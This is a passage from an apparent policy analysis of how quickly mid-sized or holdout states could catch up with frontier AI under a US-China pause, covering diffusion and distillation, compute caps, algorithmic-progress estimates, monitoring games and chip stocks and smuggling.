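where ln is the natural logarithm. Take D as 0.106, G as 0.058 and a as 0.0014, which is the speed of Gan's follower at its starting level. It catches up in about 16 months. A state with a tenth of that research needs about 36 months. Cutting research by 90 percent only slightly more than doubles the time, because diffusion does most of the work until the last stretch. Starting twice as far behind would add only another six months.

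Going past the frontier is much harder than reaching it. Diffusion can only bring a follower up to the level where the leader stopped, and beyond that the follower has only its own research. Advancing past the frontier by the same distance as the original gap takes G/a, which is about 41 months for the stronger follower and more than 400 months (over 34 years) for the weaker one. Unless the agreement lets members keep improving their AI, breakout means going past the frontier.

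Gan assumes that quadrupling research compute only doubles the speed of research, so a tenth of the research takes a hundredth of the compute. A state with a tenth of the compute would do almost a third as much research. It would reach the frozen frontier in about 25 months and need another 11 years to advance the same distance again.

The example probably overstates how fast mid-sized states could catch up, because it assumes they absorb other people's methods as quickly as China does. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out that a company that understood a rival's new method on the day of its release would still have to train a model with it, which might take three months. The Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI spend much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, so they evidently cannot copy everything. If the weaker state absorbed methods at half the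 assumed rate, it would need 59 months to reach the frontier instead of 36. Published model weights could shorten that time by giving it a near-frontier model at once.

Under the formula, halving diffusion delays the weaker follower's arrival at the frontier by 23 months, while halving its research delays it by only six. Past the frontier, diffusion no longer matters, and halving the follower's research doubles the time it needs for further advances. This suggests that if the level at which the leader stopped is already dangerous in the wrong hands, the coalition mainly has to protect its models and methods. If the danger comes from more capable systems, it mainly has to limit the follower's chips and research staff.

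### What shortens these times

The most doubtful assumption in the example is that research capacity stays constant. In Gan's full model, it doubles every year. Adding that growth to the simplified calculation gives much shorter times, especially beyond the frontier.

| Follower's own research | Time to reach the frozen frontier | Time to go as far again |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0014 a month, constant | 16 months | 41 months |
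| A tenth of that, constant | 36 months | over 400 months |
| 0.0014 a month, doubling every year | 13 months | 13 months |
| A tenth of that, doubling every year | 26 months | 32 months |

If its research grew, the weaker state would catch up in less than three years instead of 34. Its research might not grow that fast while the coalition refused to sell it chips, so the time to catch up depends heavily on whether the refusal works. Better methods could shorten the time similarly, even if the stock of chips stayed the same.

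The level at which the leader pauses also matters, because more capable AI speeds up research more. For the same compute, research runs ten times as fast at the top of Gan's scale as at the bottom, so a distance that takes the stronger follower 41 months near the bottom could take it under four months at the top. If the leader paused at the level of the best human experts, as in Plan A, there would be much less time to react once a follower reached that level than if the leader had paused earlier.

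A follower that overtakes a paused leader can still lose the race. In one of Gan's simulations, the leader pauses for 36 months and the follower passes it after a year. When the pause ends, the leader restarts and still reaches the top of the scale first, in month 39.6. At equal capability, the follower's own research is only 13 percent as fast as the leader's, and once ahead it has no one to copy. A holdout's temporary lead would be decisive only if the holdout could use it before the leader restarted, for example to disable the leader's data centres.

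### Why a pause gets harder to sustain

Growing compute also affects the deal between the great powers. If both stop improving their AI but keep installing chips, the gap between them stays the same, but a secret programme launched later would start with more compute and catch up sooner. In Gan's scenario, the follower's catch-up time is 12 months at the start of the pause, 8.6 months after a year and 5.7 months after two. An inspection system that takes ten months to detect cheating would be fast enough at first but too slow a year later.

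Gan models this as a game in which each country can pause or secretly advance. Mutual restraint is worth 2.5 to each, a race is worth 1.0, and a breakout that the other side fails to answer in time is worth 3.2. A country caught in time gets only 1.0, so cheating stops being attractive once the chance of being caught in time reaches 32 percent. But as catch-up time shrinks, reaching 32 percent takes more monitoring, which both countries have to pay for. After 18 months, the deal is worth 1.04 to each country net of monitoring costs, barely more than racing. It breaks even with racing at month 18.9, and by month 24 it is worth only 0.70.

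Several changes would move that date:

- If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last until month 31.8, close to the end of the planned 36-month pause. If it cost twice as much, the agreement could not start.
- If both countries also committed to the same safety research and could verify it, the date would move to month 25.5, because the pause would then reduce the risk by more.
- If a country needed a month to restart after discovering a violation, the date would come forward to month 14.8. With compute doubling every three months instead of every six, it would be month 10.9.

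Gan says that the values governments place on survival and control in this game are not based on evidence, so the dates are illustrations. The direction of the effect is more reliable, because it depends only on the follower's research capacity continuing to grow. Unlike Plan A, an agreement that froze both the models and the stock of chips would remove the growth in compute that drives this effect. The game's standard for deterrence is also modest, since a deterred country would still succeed 68 percent of the time if it cheated.

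This game does not directly describe a holdout, because a holdout has not accepted any inspectors. It does imply a limit on how much danger from outsiders the agreement can withstand, since two great powers that gain only 0.04 from staying in have little reason to tolerate a third country that is catching up.

### How much do followers owe to the leaders?

If diffusion supplies most of a follower's progress, stopping the leaders would also slow the follower. The evidence comes mainly from Chinese companies, which have been the most successful followers. Much of the argument is about distillation, or training one model on the outputs of a stronger one.

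According to a Fudan University (2026) memo on the dispute, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies on 23 February 2026 of distilling its Claude models on an industrial scale. Anthropic said they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* attributes over 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax and 3.4 million to Moonshot. DeepSeek, the best known of the three, had only about 150,000, too few to matter much. MiniMax and Moonshot might together have collected 150 to 400 billion tokens (fragments of text), which is 7.5 to 20 times the 20 billion that the developers of Olmo 3, an American open model, used at a comparable stage of training.

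Distillation saves a lot of compute when it works. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) cites Alibaba's figures for its Qwen3 models, where distillation took about a tenth of the chip time of reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training that produces most reasoning ability. But Alibaba was distilling its own larger model and could see the probability it gave each possible next word, while customers of a closed American model see only the text. Epoch AI guesses that distillation from outside reduces the compute needed several times over, but not tenfold. Distillation also works less well when the model being trained is smaller. DeepSeek's R1 scored 79.8 percent on a mathematics competition, while a distilled version with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6 percent and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9 percent.

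Anthropic argued in July 2026 that distillation can bring China within a few months of the American frontier, but that China has too few chips to draw level. Anthropic sells access to frontier models, so it has a commercial interest in that conclusion. Engineers elsewhere think distillation matters less. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, writes from experience at Zyphra, an AI company that distils other developers' models. At Zyphra, distilled data mostly helps a model start solving a type of problem. The large gains come afterwards from reinforcement learning, in which the model has to learn from its own attempts, and copying another model's attempts makes that learning less effective. DeepSeek's original R1 paper showed that a model could learn to reason without this initial help, though less efficiently.

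A company cut off from Claude could also buy its data elsewhere. American developers pay human experts billions of dollars to write out solutions, and China has plenty of experts. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill*, based on visits to most of the leading Chinese laboratories, reports that China does not yet have a full-fledged industry for producing such data, and that independent companies distill because they are short of good data. Laboratories inside large firms such as ByteDance and Xiaomi need distillation less because they can draw on their parent companies' data. On this account, losing access to Claude would be a temporary setback.

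The release of Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026 added evidence on both sides of the debate over how much followers depend on distillation. By one user's count, the model said it was Claude about one time in ten, which suggests that its training data included Claude's outputs. But Moonshot reported that changes to K3's architecture, data and training made it 2.5 times as efficient with compute as its predecessor. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* concludes that distillation contributed "at most to a relatively small degree". The only attempt to estimate each factor's share is a guess by the researcher Gavin Leech, quoted in *On Kimi K3* on the blog thezvi. He attributed 15 percent of K3's unusually large benchmark gains to distillation from Claude, 10 percent to new inventions, and most of the rest to training that suited the benchmarks better than real work.

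Distillation is only one form of diffusion, and published research may matter more. Lawfare recalls that Google published the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, in 2017, and that OpenAI used it to overtake Google. Sometimes knowing that something is possible is enough for others to reproduce it. Epoch AI describes how a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-folding system, within seven months of its release. Several companies built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one, although OpenAI had published little about how it worked. A pause would leave all of this knowledge available. It would stop the supply of new results only if the leaders stopped producing them or kept them secret.

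If the sceptics are right that Chinese companies owe little of their progress to American ones, Chinese companies' own research must be stronger than Gan assumes, and they would catch a halted leader sooner. When Gan lowers diffusion's share of initial progress from 81 to 41 percent and raises the follower's own research to compensate, catch-up time drops from 12 months to 7.6. Such a follower would also keep advancing fairly quickly after it caught up.

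### Would it be enough for the United States to slow down alone?

In *America First*, mtslive suggests that if Chinese progress follows American progress, slowing American models alone might slow everyone, with "no treaty required". mtslive calls this speculation and asks for a measure of how much of each foreign model derives from American ones. The essay cites Leech's estimate of 15 percent in support, but that is not much dependence. The AI Futures Project makes the more limited argument that an American slowdown would leave Chinese companies with weaker models to distil and worse algorithms to steal, and that the United States could speed up again if China came close.

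On strategy, thezvi believes that China has deliberately chosen to follow quickly and cheaply, and that switching to leading would be difficult, expensive and slow even if America paused. A follower can see which ideas worked and skip the failures that a leader has to pay for. Epoch AI finds that most of the important inventions so far have come from the companies with the most compute.

A follower could still overtake the leader eventually. Interconnects gives the example of a smaller Claude model that was trained partly on a larger one's outputs and was, for a time, Anthropic's best. In Gan's analysis, the leader can pause alone for 12 months before the follower overtakes it. If the leader slows down instead of stopping, it can stay ahead by using 0.86 percent of its compute for capability research, compared with 50 percent at full speed. But its lead shrinks until it has almost no time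 to respond to anything.

In Gan's simulation, a pause by the leader alone lowers the risk of catastrophe from 80 percent to 29 percent, nearly as much as a joint pause of the same length. That result assumes that the first country to reach the top of the scale can end the danger from the other. If the follower continues regardless, the risk is 94 percent, only slightly below the 99 percent from a race.

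Mid-sized states would gain from an American slowdown that China did not join, because they could learn from China instead. Moonshot and several other Chinese companies publish their best models, so the models available to everyone else would keep improving as fast as China could improve them. If both powers paused, these states would have nobody further ahead to copy and would need their own research to get past the point where the leaders stopped.

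## How much computing would a holdout need, and how quickly does that fall?

A holdout would need chips to train and test its own models before it could get past the point where the leaders stopped. An H100 rarely reaches its top speed of 989 trillion operations a second, because chips in a large training run often wait for data from one another. At 40 percent of top speed, a typical rate, one chip performs about 3.4 × 10¹⁹ operations a day. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the cap in the MIRI draft, would then take about a month on 1,000 chips, or five years on 16. Scher and colleagues estimate two years on 16 chips because they assume 50 percent utilisation and 8-bit arithmetic, which H100s perform twice as fast.

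The largest training run of known size produced Grok 4, which the American company xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that run used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 500 times the cap. Developers seldom publish such figures, so the size of the latest runs is uncertain. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that frontier training compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020. If that pace continued after Grok 4, the largest runs of late 2026 would use about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

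| H100-equivalents | 10²⁴ FLOP (MIRI cap) | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP (Grok 4) | 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP (trend for late 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 2,500 years | 25,000 years |
| 180 | 5 months | 220 years | 2,200 years |
| 1,000 | 1 month | 40 years | 400 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 4 years | 40 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 5 months | 4 years |
| 1.5 million | half an hour | 10 days | 3 months |

The second row is roughly one Nvidia GB200 NVL72, a cabinet with 72 newer chips. The last row is Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest known AI data centre.

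These times cover the final run but not the experiments before it. Size is also an imperfect guide to capability. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that testers did not find Grok 4 markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5.

### How researchers measure algorithmic progress

The table also assumes that methods stay the same. Algorithmic progress reduces the compute needed for a given capability, and researchers express it as a yearly factor. If the factor is three, matching this year's model next year will take a third of the compute.

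There are two main ways to estimate the factor. One is to pick a benchmark score, find the models that reached it with less compute than any model before them, and draw a line through those models. The other is to fit an equation that relates compute, date and performance to a large set of models. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) did this for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. As *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports, they found that the pre-training compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, or close to threefold progress a year. Their original margin of error was about twofold to sixfold a year, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still gives that range.

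Newer estimates are mostly higher. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Scher, fits trend lines to models from 2023 to 2025. The median line gives 16-fold progress a year, and an average that Scher weighted by judgement gives 60-fold. Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher who disputed Scher's method, agreed that threefold is too low.

Anson Ho's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (Epoch AI, 2026) collects these and other results, including work by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025).

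| Estimate | Method | Reduction in compute per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Equation, pre-training only | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 (with updated data) |
| Whitfill and colleagues (2025) | Equation, mostly pre-training | 3-fold | 2 to 40 |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Equation, mostly pre-training | 6-fold | 2 to 50 |
| Scher (2025) | Lines through the most efficient models | 16-fold or 60-fold; 20-fold expected | 2 to 200 |
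| Ho (2026) | Personal judgement, including post-training | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) summarizes the estimates in the literature as ranging from 3-fold to 60-fold. They differ partly because researchers counted different things. The lowest estimate covers only the period up to 2023, before developers began training models to reason at length. Epoch AI researchers estimate that this change improved models about as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training compute. Distillation also inflates some estimates, because analysts count the compute used for the small model but not for its teacher.

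The data are also limited. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, with similar scores and roughly a fifth of the training compute. The difference probably reflects one company's better methods, since as a trend it would mean that the compute needed falls 240-million-fold a year. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that developers differ by up to 61-fold in the compute they need for the same capability, while improvements shared across the industry reduced that compute only 7.5-fold over the period it covers. A holdout without a leading company's methods could therefore need far more compute than that company did.

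Similar figures can also mislead, because they may not measure the same thing. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three well-known figures between threefold and fourfold, but one measures pre-training compute, another is a guess by Amodei, and the third comes from the falling price of running models.

The higher estimates measure how little computing it takes to reproduce an existing capability, so they apply better to a holdout copying the frontier than to one trying to pass it.

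### What the estimates imply for a holdout

Grok 4 used 500 times as much computing as the MIRI cap allows. If the computing needed to reach a given capability falls threefold a year, anyone could train a model as capable as Grok 4 within the cap after 5.7 years. At tenfold a year it would take 2.7 years, and at sixtyfold 1.5. If the largest runs now use 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, matching them within the cap would take 7.8 years at threefold and 2.1 at sixtyfold.

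A state facing a forty-year training run would do better to wait for improved methods. Suppose the run would take T years today and methods improve g-fold a year. A state that waits t years before starting will finish after

t + T/gᵗ

years. The best time to start is when the run has shrunk to 1/ln(g) years, which is 11 months at threefold progress and 3 months at sixtyfold. Epoch AI has similarly estimated that training runs longer than about nine months are inefficient for companies. With the best timing, matching Grok 4 would take this long:

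| H100-equivalents | No progress | 3-fold a year | 10-fold a year | 60-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2,500 years | 8.1 years | 4.2 years | 2.5 years |
| 1,000 | 40 years | 4.4 years | 2.4 years | 1.5 years |
| 10,000 | 4 years | 2.3 years | 1.4 years | 11 months |

If methods did not improve, having 1,000 chips instead of 16 would save a holdout more than two thousand years. If methods improve threefold a year, the extra chips save less than four years, and at sixtyfold a year they save only one. So when methods improve quickly, a coalition gains little time by limiting a holdout's chips.

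These figures are optimistic for the holdout. They assume that it learns of every improvement immediately and uses no computing for experiments. They also assume, most doubtfully, that progress continues at its old pace after the leaders stop.

### Would progress slow down under a pause?

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, give the main reason to expect algorithmic progress to slow. They removed well-known improvements from a small language model and measured how much more compute it then needed. Together, the improvements they tested reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 10. Including published estimates for better data and a few other changes raised the total to a factor of 76. Ho and colleagues' 2024 analysis had implied a 22,000-fold reduction from 2012 to 2023.

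Gundlach and colleagues then compared the transformer with the LSTM, an older design, at several sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. The transformer's advantage thus grew with the size of the run. Extrapolated to the larger runs of 2023, their results give a total efficiency gain of 3,360-fold. On a logarithmic scale, 88 percent of that gain came from two changes, the transformer and a better balance between model size and training data. Much of what looked like a steady flow of inventions may therefore have been two inventions whose benefits grew with the size of training runs.

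If runs stopped growing, those extra gains would stop too. In the reconstruction, improvements that work equally well at any size give only a 2.6-fold gain over eleven years. The gain rises to about 13-fold if we include the highest figures that Gundlach and colleagues accept for data and their figure for better ways of splitting text into tokens. At that pace, the 500-fold gap would take about 27 years to close. That estimate is close to the slowest plausible case, since it leaves out post-training and assumes that nobody makes another advance as large as the transformer.

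The largest model in these experiments had only 29 million parameters, however, and Ho objects that the conclusions depend on extrapolating across five orders of magnitude. A state with few chips can get more than the 76-fold gain, because it can already train transformers at a scale where they work well. The 76-fold figure applies to runs of about 10¹⁵ FLOP, which one H100 completes in three seconds. Sixteen H100s can perform 2 × 10²³ FLOP in a year, which is more than Gundlach and colleagues assumed for the 2023 runs when they calculated the 3,360-fold gain.

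Better data may also matter more than better algorithms. Ho thinks better data explains why models improved in the year before February 2026 without much growth in training compute. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han compared the gains from newer models with the gains from newer data, using open versions of both from 2019 to 2025. On a simple reading of their results, which they qualify, data engineering produced most of the progress from 2019 to 2024. This would help a holdout, because a good dataset is easy to copy.

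The NanoGPT speedrun is a contest at a fixed small scale, in which volunteers compete to train a small language model to a set standard as fast as possible. METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI systems, found that contestants cut the time 31-fold between May 2024 and March 2026, or about 6.5-fold a year. Ideas imported from research elsewhere contributed a 6.7-fold speedup, adapted ideas 3.0-fold and new inventions only 1.6-fold. A holdout cut off from new research elsewhere would have to rely on its own inventions, though new inventions made up a third of the contest's later records.

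Researchers might also change what they look for. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case with the formula

C = min(A, T) × T

where C is capability, A is the quality of algorithms and T is training compute. Once A is larger than T, better algorithms add nothing until compute grows. The paper then considers another explanation for the pattern that Gundlach and colleagues found: researchers may have developed methods that favour large runs because they expected runs to keep growing. Under a pause, they would have good reason to develop methods for small ones.

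### Automated research and sudden jumps

AI systems that do research could keep progress going even if training runs stopped growing. Eth and Davidson argue in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that the first systems able to take over AI development completely might produce dramatically better ones within months, without more chips. This requires each doubling of total research effort to more than double the efficiency of AI software. If efficiency less than doubles, each round of improvement is slower than the last. Published estimates disagree on whether the requirement is met. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that a shortage of training data would slow the process but not stop it.

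Ho expects a shortage of compute to greatly slow progress, but still gives about a 15 percent chance to a 100,000-fold efficiency gain in one year. That gain would be many times larger than needed to close the gap between Grok 4 and the cap.

An early measurement suggests that in mid-2026 AI agents were better value than human researchers only on small budgets, if at all. In July, METR (2026) tested agents on the NanoGPT speedrun and found that humans became better value above a budget somewhere between zero and $3,000. At the time, a further 1 percent improvement cost roughly $2,500 in human labour. The result is preliminary and covers one narrow task. A holdout would also need chips to run its automated researchers and test their ideas, so a state with few chips would gain less from automation than a great power that secretly automated its research.

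Progress can also come in jumps. Ho and colleagues' 2024 paper estimated that one idea, the transformer, cut the compute needed 7.2-fold, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* puts the reduction at 10-fold to 50-fold in large runs. Scher and colleagues expect that much better methods remain to be found, because people learn from far less data than current models do. They worry more about jumps than steady progress because a coalition might get no warning of a jump.

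### Why the limits have to fall, and what research restrictions buy

To hold capability constant, the coalition would have to lower the cap as fast as methods improve. If methods improve threefold a year, the MIRI cap would have to drop from 10²⁴ to 10²² FLOP in a little over four years, and would then cover runs that the draft now leaves unsupervised. The largest cluster allowed to go unmonitored would have to shrink from 16 H100s to one in two and a half years, or in eight months if methods improve sixtyfold a year.

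The draft would let the head of its technical body lower a limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the United States and China both approved it. Small clusters are also harder to find than large ones. Eventually inspectors would have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider undesirable and possibly unworkable.

Research restrictions are meant to postpone that point. If they cut algorithmic progress from threefold to 1.5-fold a year, the 500-fold gap would take 15 years to close instead of 5.7. Limits on chip sales cannot do this alone. Epoch AI finds that the computing power a dollar buys has grown by 49 percent a year since 2023. At that rate it would grow about sevenfold in five years, while threefold annual algorithmic progress would compound to 243-fold.

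Scher and colleagues call such restrictions "normally a bad idea" and try to keep them narrow. Their enforcement plan includes interviews with researchers, checks on where they work, and auditors inside high-risk organisations. Inspectors would also watch approved training runs for unfamiliar methods, which could reveal secret research. The closest precedent is American nuclear law, under which certain information about weapons is secret from the moment anyone produces it, even in a private company. Another precedent is from 1975, when biologists agreed among themselves to avoid some dangerous experiments with recombinant DNA.

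The research restrictions don't bind a holdout, which could hire researchers who lost jobs elsewhere. They would slow the holdout much less if small teams or AI systems can make progress without large experiments. Barnett still thinks governments will need some restrictions on research to hold AI back for more than a few months.

### How governments could lose the option

Barnett, who also worked on the MIRI draft, lists fifteen ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. They fall into four groups: chips spread beyond tracking, training limits stop working, someone builds a catastrophically dangerous model, or politics makes restraint impossible. Many of them reinforce one another; for example, untracked chips pose a greater risk as AI methods improve.

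Barnett also rates how easily governments could undo each development. They could reverse a refusal to accept inspectors or a failure to deter violations. Recovering widely scattered chips would be difficult. Algorithmic progress is almost impossible to reverse because nobody can make people forget a method. The creation of a dangerous model is also almost impossible to reverse because a government cannot prove that it has deleted every copy.

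Scher and colleagues offer a more reassuring estimate: if the world decommissioned its AI chips and the supply chain behind them, a country might need a decade or more to build what it needed for superintelligence. Their draft does not call for decommissioning on that scale, and they say the delay depends on algorithms not improving. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year for ten years, the compute needed for a given capability would fall about 59,000-fold, and a state might no longer need most of the factories it had set out to build.

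Barnett warns that nobody can say when such a change would become decisive. Researchers do not know how many untracked chips are too many, or how to tell whether a model could set off runaway progress. Governments might recognise a point of no return only after passing it. This uncertainty is a reason to act early, but it sets no deadline, and a sceptic could make the same argument at any level of AI capability.

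The measures Barnett recommends are much less burdensome than a pause. Governments would track existing chips, develop ways to monitor their use, require companies to report new capabilities, and open talks between the United States and China. They would also keep chipmaking equipment away from countries unlikely to accept inspections later, and encourage small buyers to rent computing power instead of owning chips.

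## How many chips could a mid-sized state own, buy or smuggle?

A holdout that owns its chips can keep running them after every supplier has cut it off. By Epoch AI's count, chip makers had sold AI computing power equal to about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, of which about 16 million was running. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which draws on customs records, puts 72 percent of the AI computing power delivered since 2022 in the United States and about 10 percent in China. If the remaining 18 percent share also applies to the 20 million sold, all other countries together had about 3.6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025.

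That may be too high. MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), a bank newsletter that also uses Epoch AI's data, puts the European Union's share of the world's computing power below 5 percent and that of all remaining countries at 5 percent, which would make less than 2 million. Different methods probably explain part of the gap. Before they had the customs data, researchers mostly relied on catalogues of known large clusters, such as the one behind *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). Using cluster data for May 2025, Epoch AI found that Germany, Japan and France, which used to lead in scientific supercomputing, had only marginal shares. Catalogues miss whatever owners don't disclose, so the Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese figures as lower bounds.

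The number of chips is a poor guide to computing power. China has about 18 percent of the world's AI chips but only 10 percent of the computing power, because many of its chips are less powerful, according to a Taiwanese news report by 何 (2026), *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*.

### National projects

Several mid-sized states have plans that would greatly enlarge their stocks. The conversions below count each of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips as 2.5 H100s.

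| Country | Project | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Nvidia's supply plan for the government and four companies, October 2025 | 260,000 | up to 650,000 |
| UAE | American licence for the company G42, November 2025 | 35,000 | 88,000 |
| Saudi Arabia | American licence for the company Humain, November 2025 | 35,000 | 88,000 |
| India | IndiaAI Mission, which subsidises chips for local developers | 38,000 | mixed types |
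| Germany | JUPITER supercomputer | 24,000 | 24,000 |
| Japan | ABCI 3.0 supercomputer | 6,000 | 6,000 |

South Korea's plan is the largest, but Nvidia will deliver the chips over several years, and only about 50,000 are for the government. Samsung, SK Group, Hyundai and the internet company Naver would get the rest.

Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* assumes that Europe had about 5 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, or about a million H100-equivalents. Most of it is in the Nordic countries. The forecast adds up known and announced data centres and projects that Europe will reach around 2 gigawatts by the end of 2026. OpenAI alone was using 1.9 gigawatts a year earlier. By 2031 Europe would have almost 21 gigawatts, 37 percent of it in France. If France got as much computing power per gigawatt as OpenAI did in 2025, its share would be about 7 million H100-equivalents.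 Announced data centres often open late or never, so this is closer to an upper estimate than a prediction.

### Whose chips are they?

Many of the chips on a mid-sized state's soil belong to foreign companies. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) separates what a country's companies do from what happens on its territory. Swiss companies hold nine positions in the AI supply chain, but only one involves production or operations in Switzerland. Vietnamese companies hold one position, while four positions involve production or operations in Vietnam. Liu and Turobov add that neither a company's nationality nor the location of its operations gives a government control on its own.

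Malaysia is the clearest example for data centres, with American and Chinese technology companies spending billions of dollars on huge sites there (Satariano and Wu, 2026, *O país improvável que virou um polo da corrida global da IA*). In the Gulf, local and foreign companies divide the work. Under the 2025 plan for Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt data centre in Abu Dhabi, the Emirati company G42 builds the site and OpenAI and Oracle operate it.

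Counting by owner gives a similar total to counting by location. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Everyone else owned 5.8 million H100-equivalents. Excluding roughly 2 million in China and 600,000 at xAI, about 3 million remain, many of which belong to smaller American cloud companies. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* also points out that the owners are often not the users, since most frontier developers rent the chips they train on.

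A government could seize foreign-run chips on its territory. The chips would probably still work, since Nvidia says it builds no kill switch into them. But the operator could erase its software and withdraw its engineers, and the state would have to rebuild the system without spare parts or help from the manufacturer. The seizure would also be public within hours, so a government that wanted to hide its programme would do better with chips it had bought. A coalition could reduce the risk by having its companies move their chips out of countries it didn't trust before the agreement took effect.

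### A small share of a fast-growing total

Total AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. The computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. If the total grew 2.6-fold over 2026, it would rise from 20 million H100-equivalents to 52 million, and a state that kept a half-percent share would go from 100,000 to 260,000.

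Mid-sized states are losing share. 何 reports that the United States took 78 percent of new computing power in the first half of 2026. If China still took about 10 percent, everyone else received 12 percent. But 12 percent of the 32 million H100-equivalents added in this projection is 3.8 million, more than all these countries had at the start of the year.

In one quarter of 2026, the American company Broadcom shipped TPUs, Google's own AI chips, with the computing power of 2 million H100s, about as much as all of China had at the end of 2025. Delaying an agreement by a year would therefore matter more than most of the differences between the countries in the table above.

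### What could a holdout make for itself?

Making an AI chip takes four main steps. An American company, usually Nvidia, designs the circuit using mostly American software. TSMC then builds the circuit on a disc of silicon, one layer at a time. For the finest layers it needs ASML's extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which project the pattern onto the disc with light of a very short wavelength. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States supply high-bandwidth memory, which Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* describes as stacks of memory placed next to the processor to feed it data. Finally, a factory joins the processor and memory in one package. Almost all advanced AI chips go through this step in Taiwan, so customs records can show where they end up.

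If China joined the coalition, most holdouts could make almost no useful chips on their own. South Korea is the main exception, because Samsung has ASML's machines and produces both advanced processors and high-bandwidth memory. South Korea could probably keep making AI chips for a while, but it would still depend on American and Japanese equipment and materials, and on ASML's engineers to service the machines.

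Other states would have to start with much older technology. Google's first TPU, from 2015, used a 28-nanometre process, which is where the MIRI draft's export rules begin. It performed 92 trillion 8-bit operations a second, about a twentieth of what an H100 can do, and could run models but not train them. A state that designed a training chip for this process might need more than 20 of them to replace one H100. It would first need a factory, and the coalition would refuse to sell it the equipment.

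If China stayed outside the slowdown, holdouts could also turn to Huawei, which designs AI chips that Chinese factories make without ASML's best machines. But Huawei has little to spare. *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. If Nvidia accounts for half of the 32 million H100-equivalents projected above, that is less than 640,000. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has a capacity of about 100,000 H100-equivalents, 7 percent of Colossus 2's.

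Without foreign memory chips, Huawei's output could drop to around 1 percent of Nvidia's by 2028. South Korea's cooperation would therefore limit what China could make as well as what smaller holdouts could buy.

### How much do smugglers move?

Almost all known chip smuggling has served Chinese buyers, although *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) also covers shipments to Russia. Selling restricted chips is legal inside China, so the quantities smuggled there show how many chips determined buyers can get past American controls when their own government does not object.

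Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), an American think tank, estimated that smugglers brought 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a 90 percent range of 20,000 to 800,000. They multiplied the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each seller handled, using journalists' interviews with dealers. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which builds on their method, uses ranges of 38 to 150 sellers and 204 to 12,000 chips per seller for 2024. Middle values of 75 sellers and 1,600 chips each would give 120,000. Most of the uncertainty comes from the number of chips per seller, because some dealers told reporters they sold a few dozen chips a month and others described single orders of 2,000.

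Later estimates are higher. Epoch AI puts the total through 2025 at 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. A total of 660,000 would be about a third of China's AI computing power. Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, estimates 452,000. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate of over 450,000 chips for 2024 and 2025, enough for one or two of the largest AI supercomputers of early 2026.

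Epoch AI made its estimate in two ways. First, it added up alleged diversions, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling to get about 530,000. For this adjustment, it guessed that investigators detect about a quarter of the total, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. Second, it used its own version of the CNAS method, which gave about 700,000. Both calculations draw on some of the same news reports, so their agreement is only modest support for the estimate.

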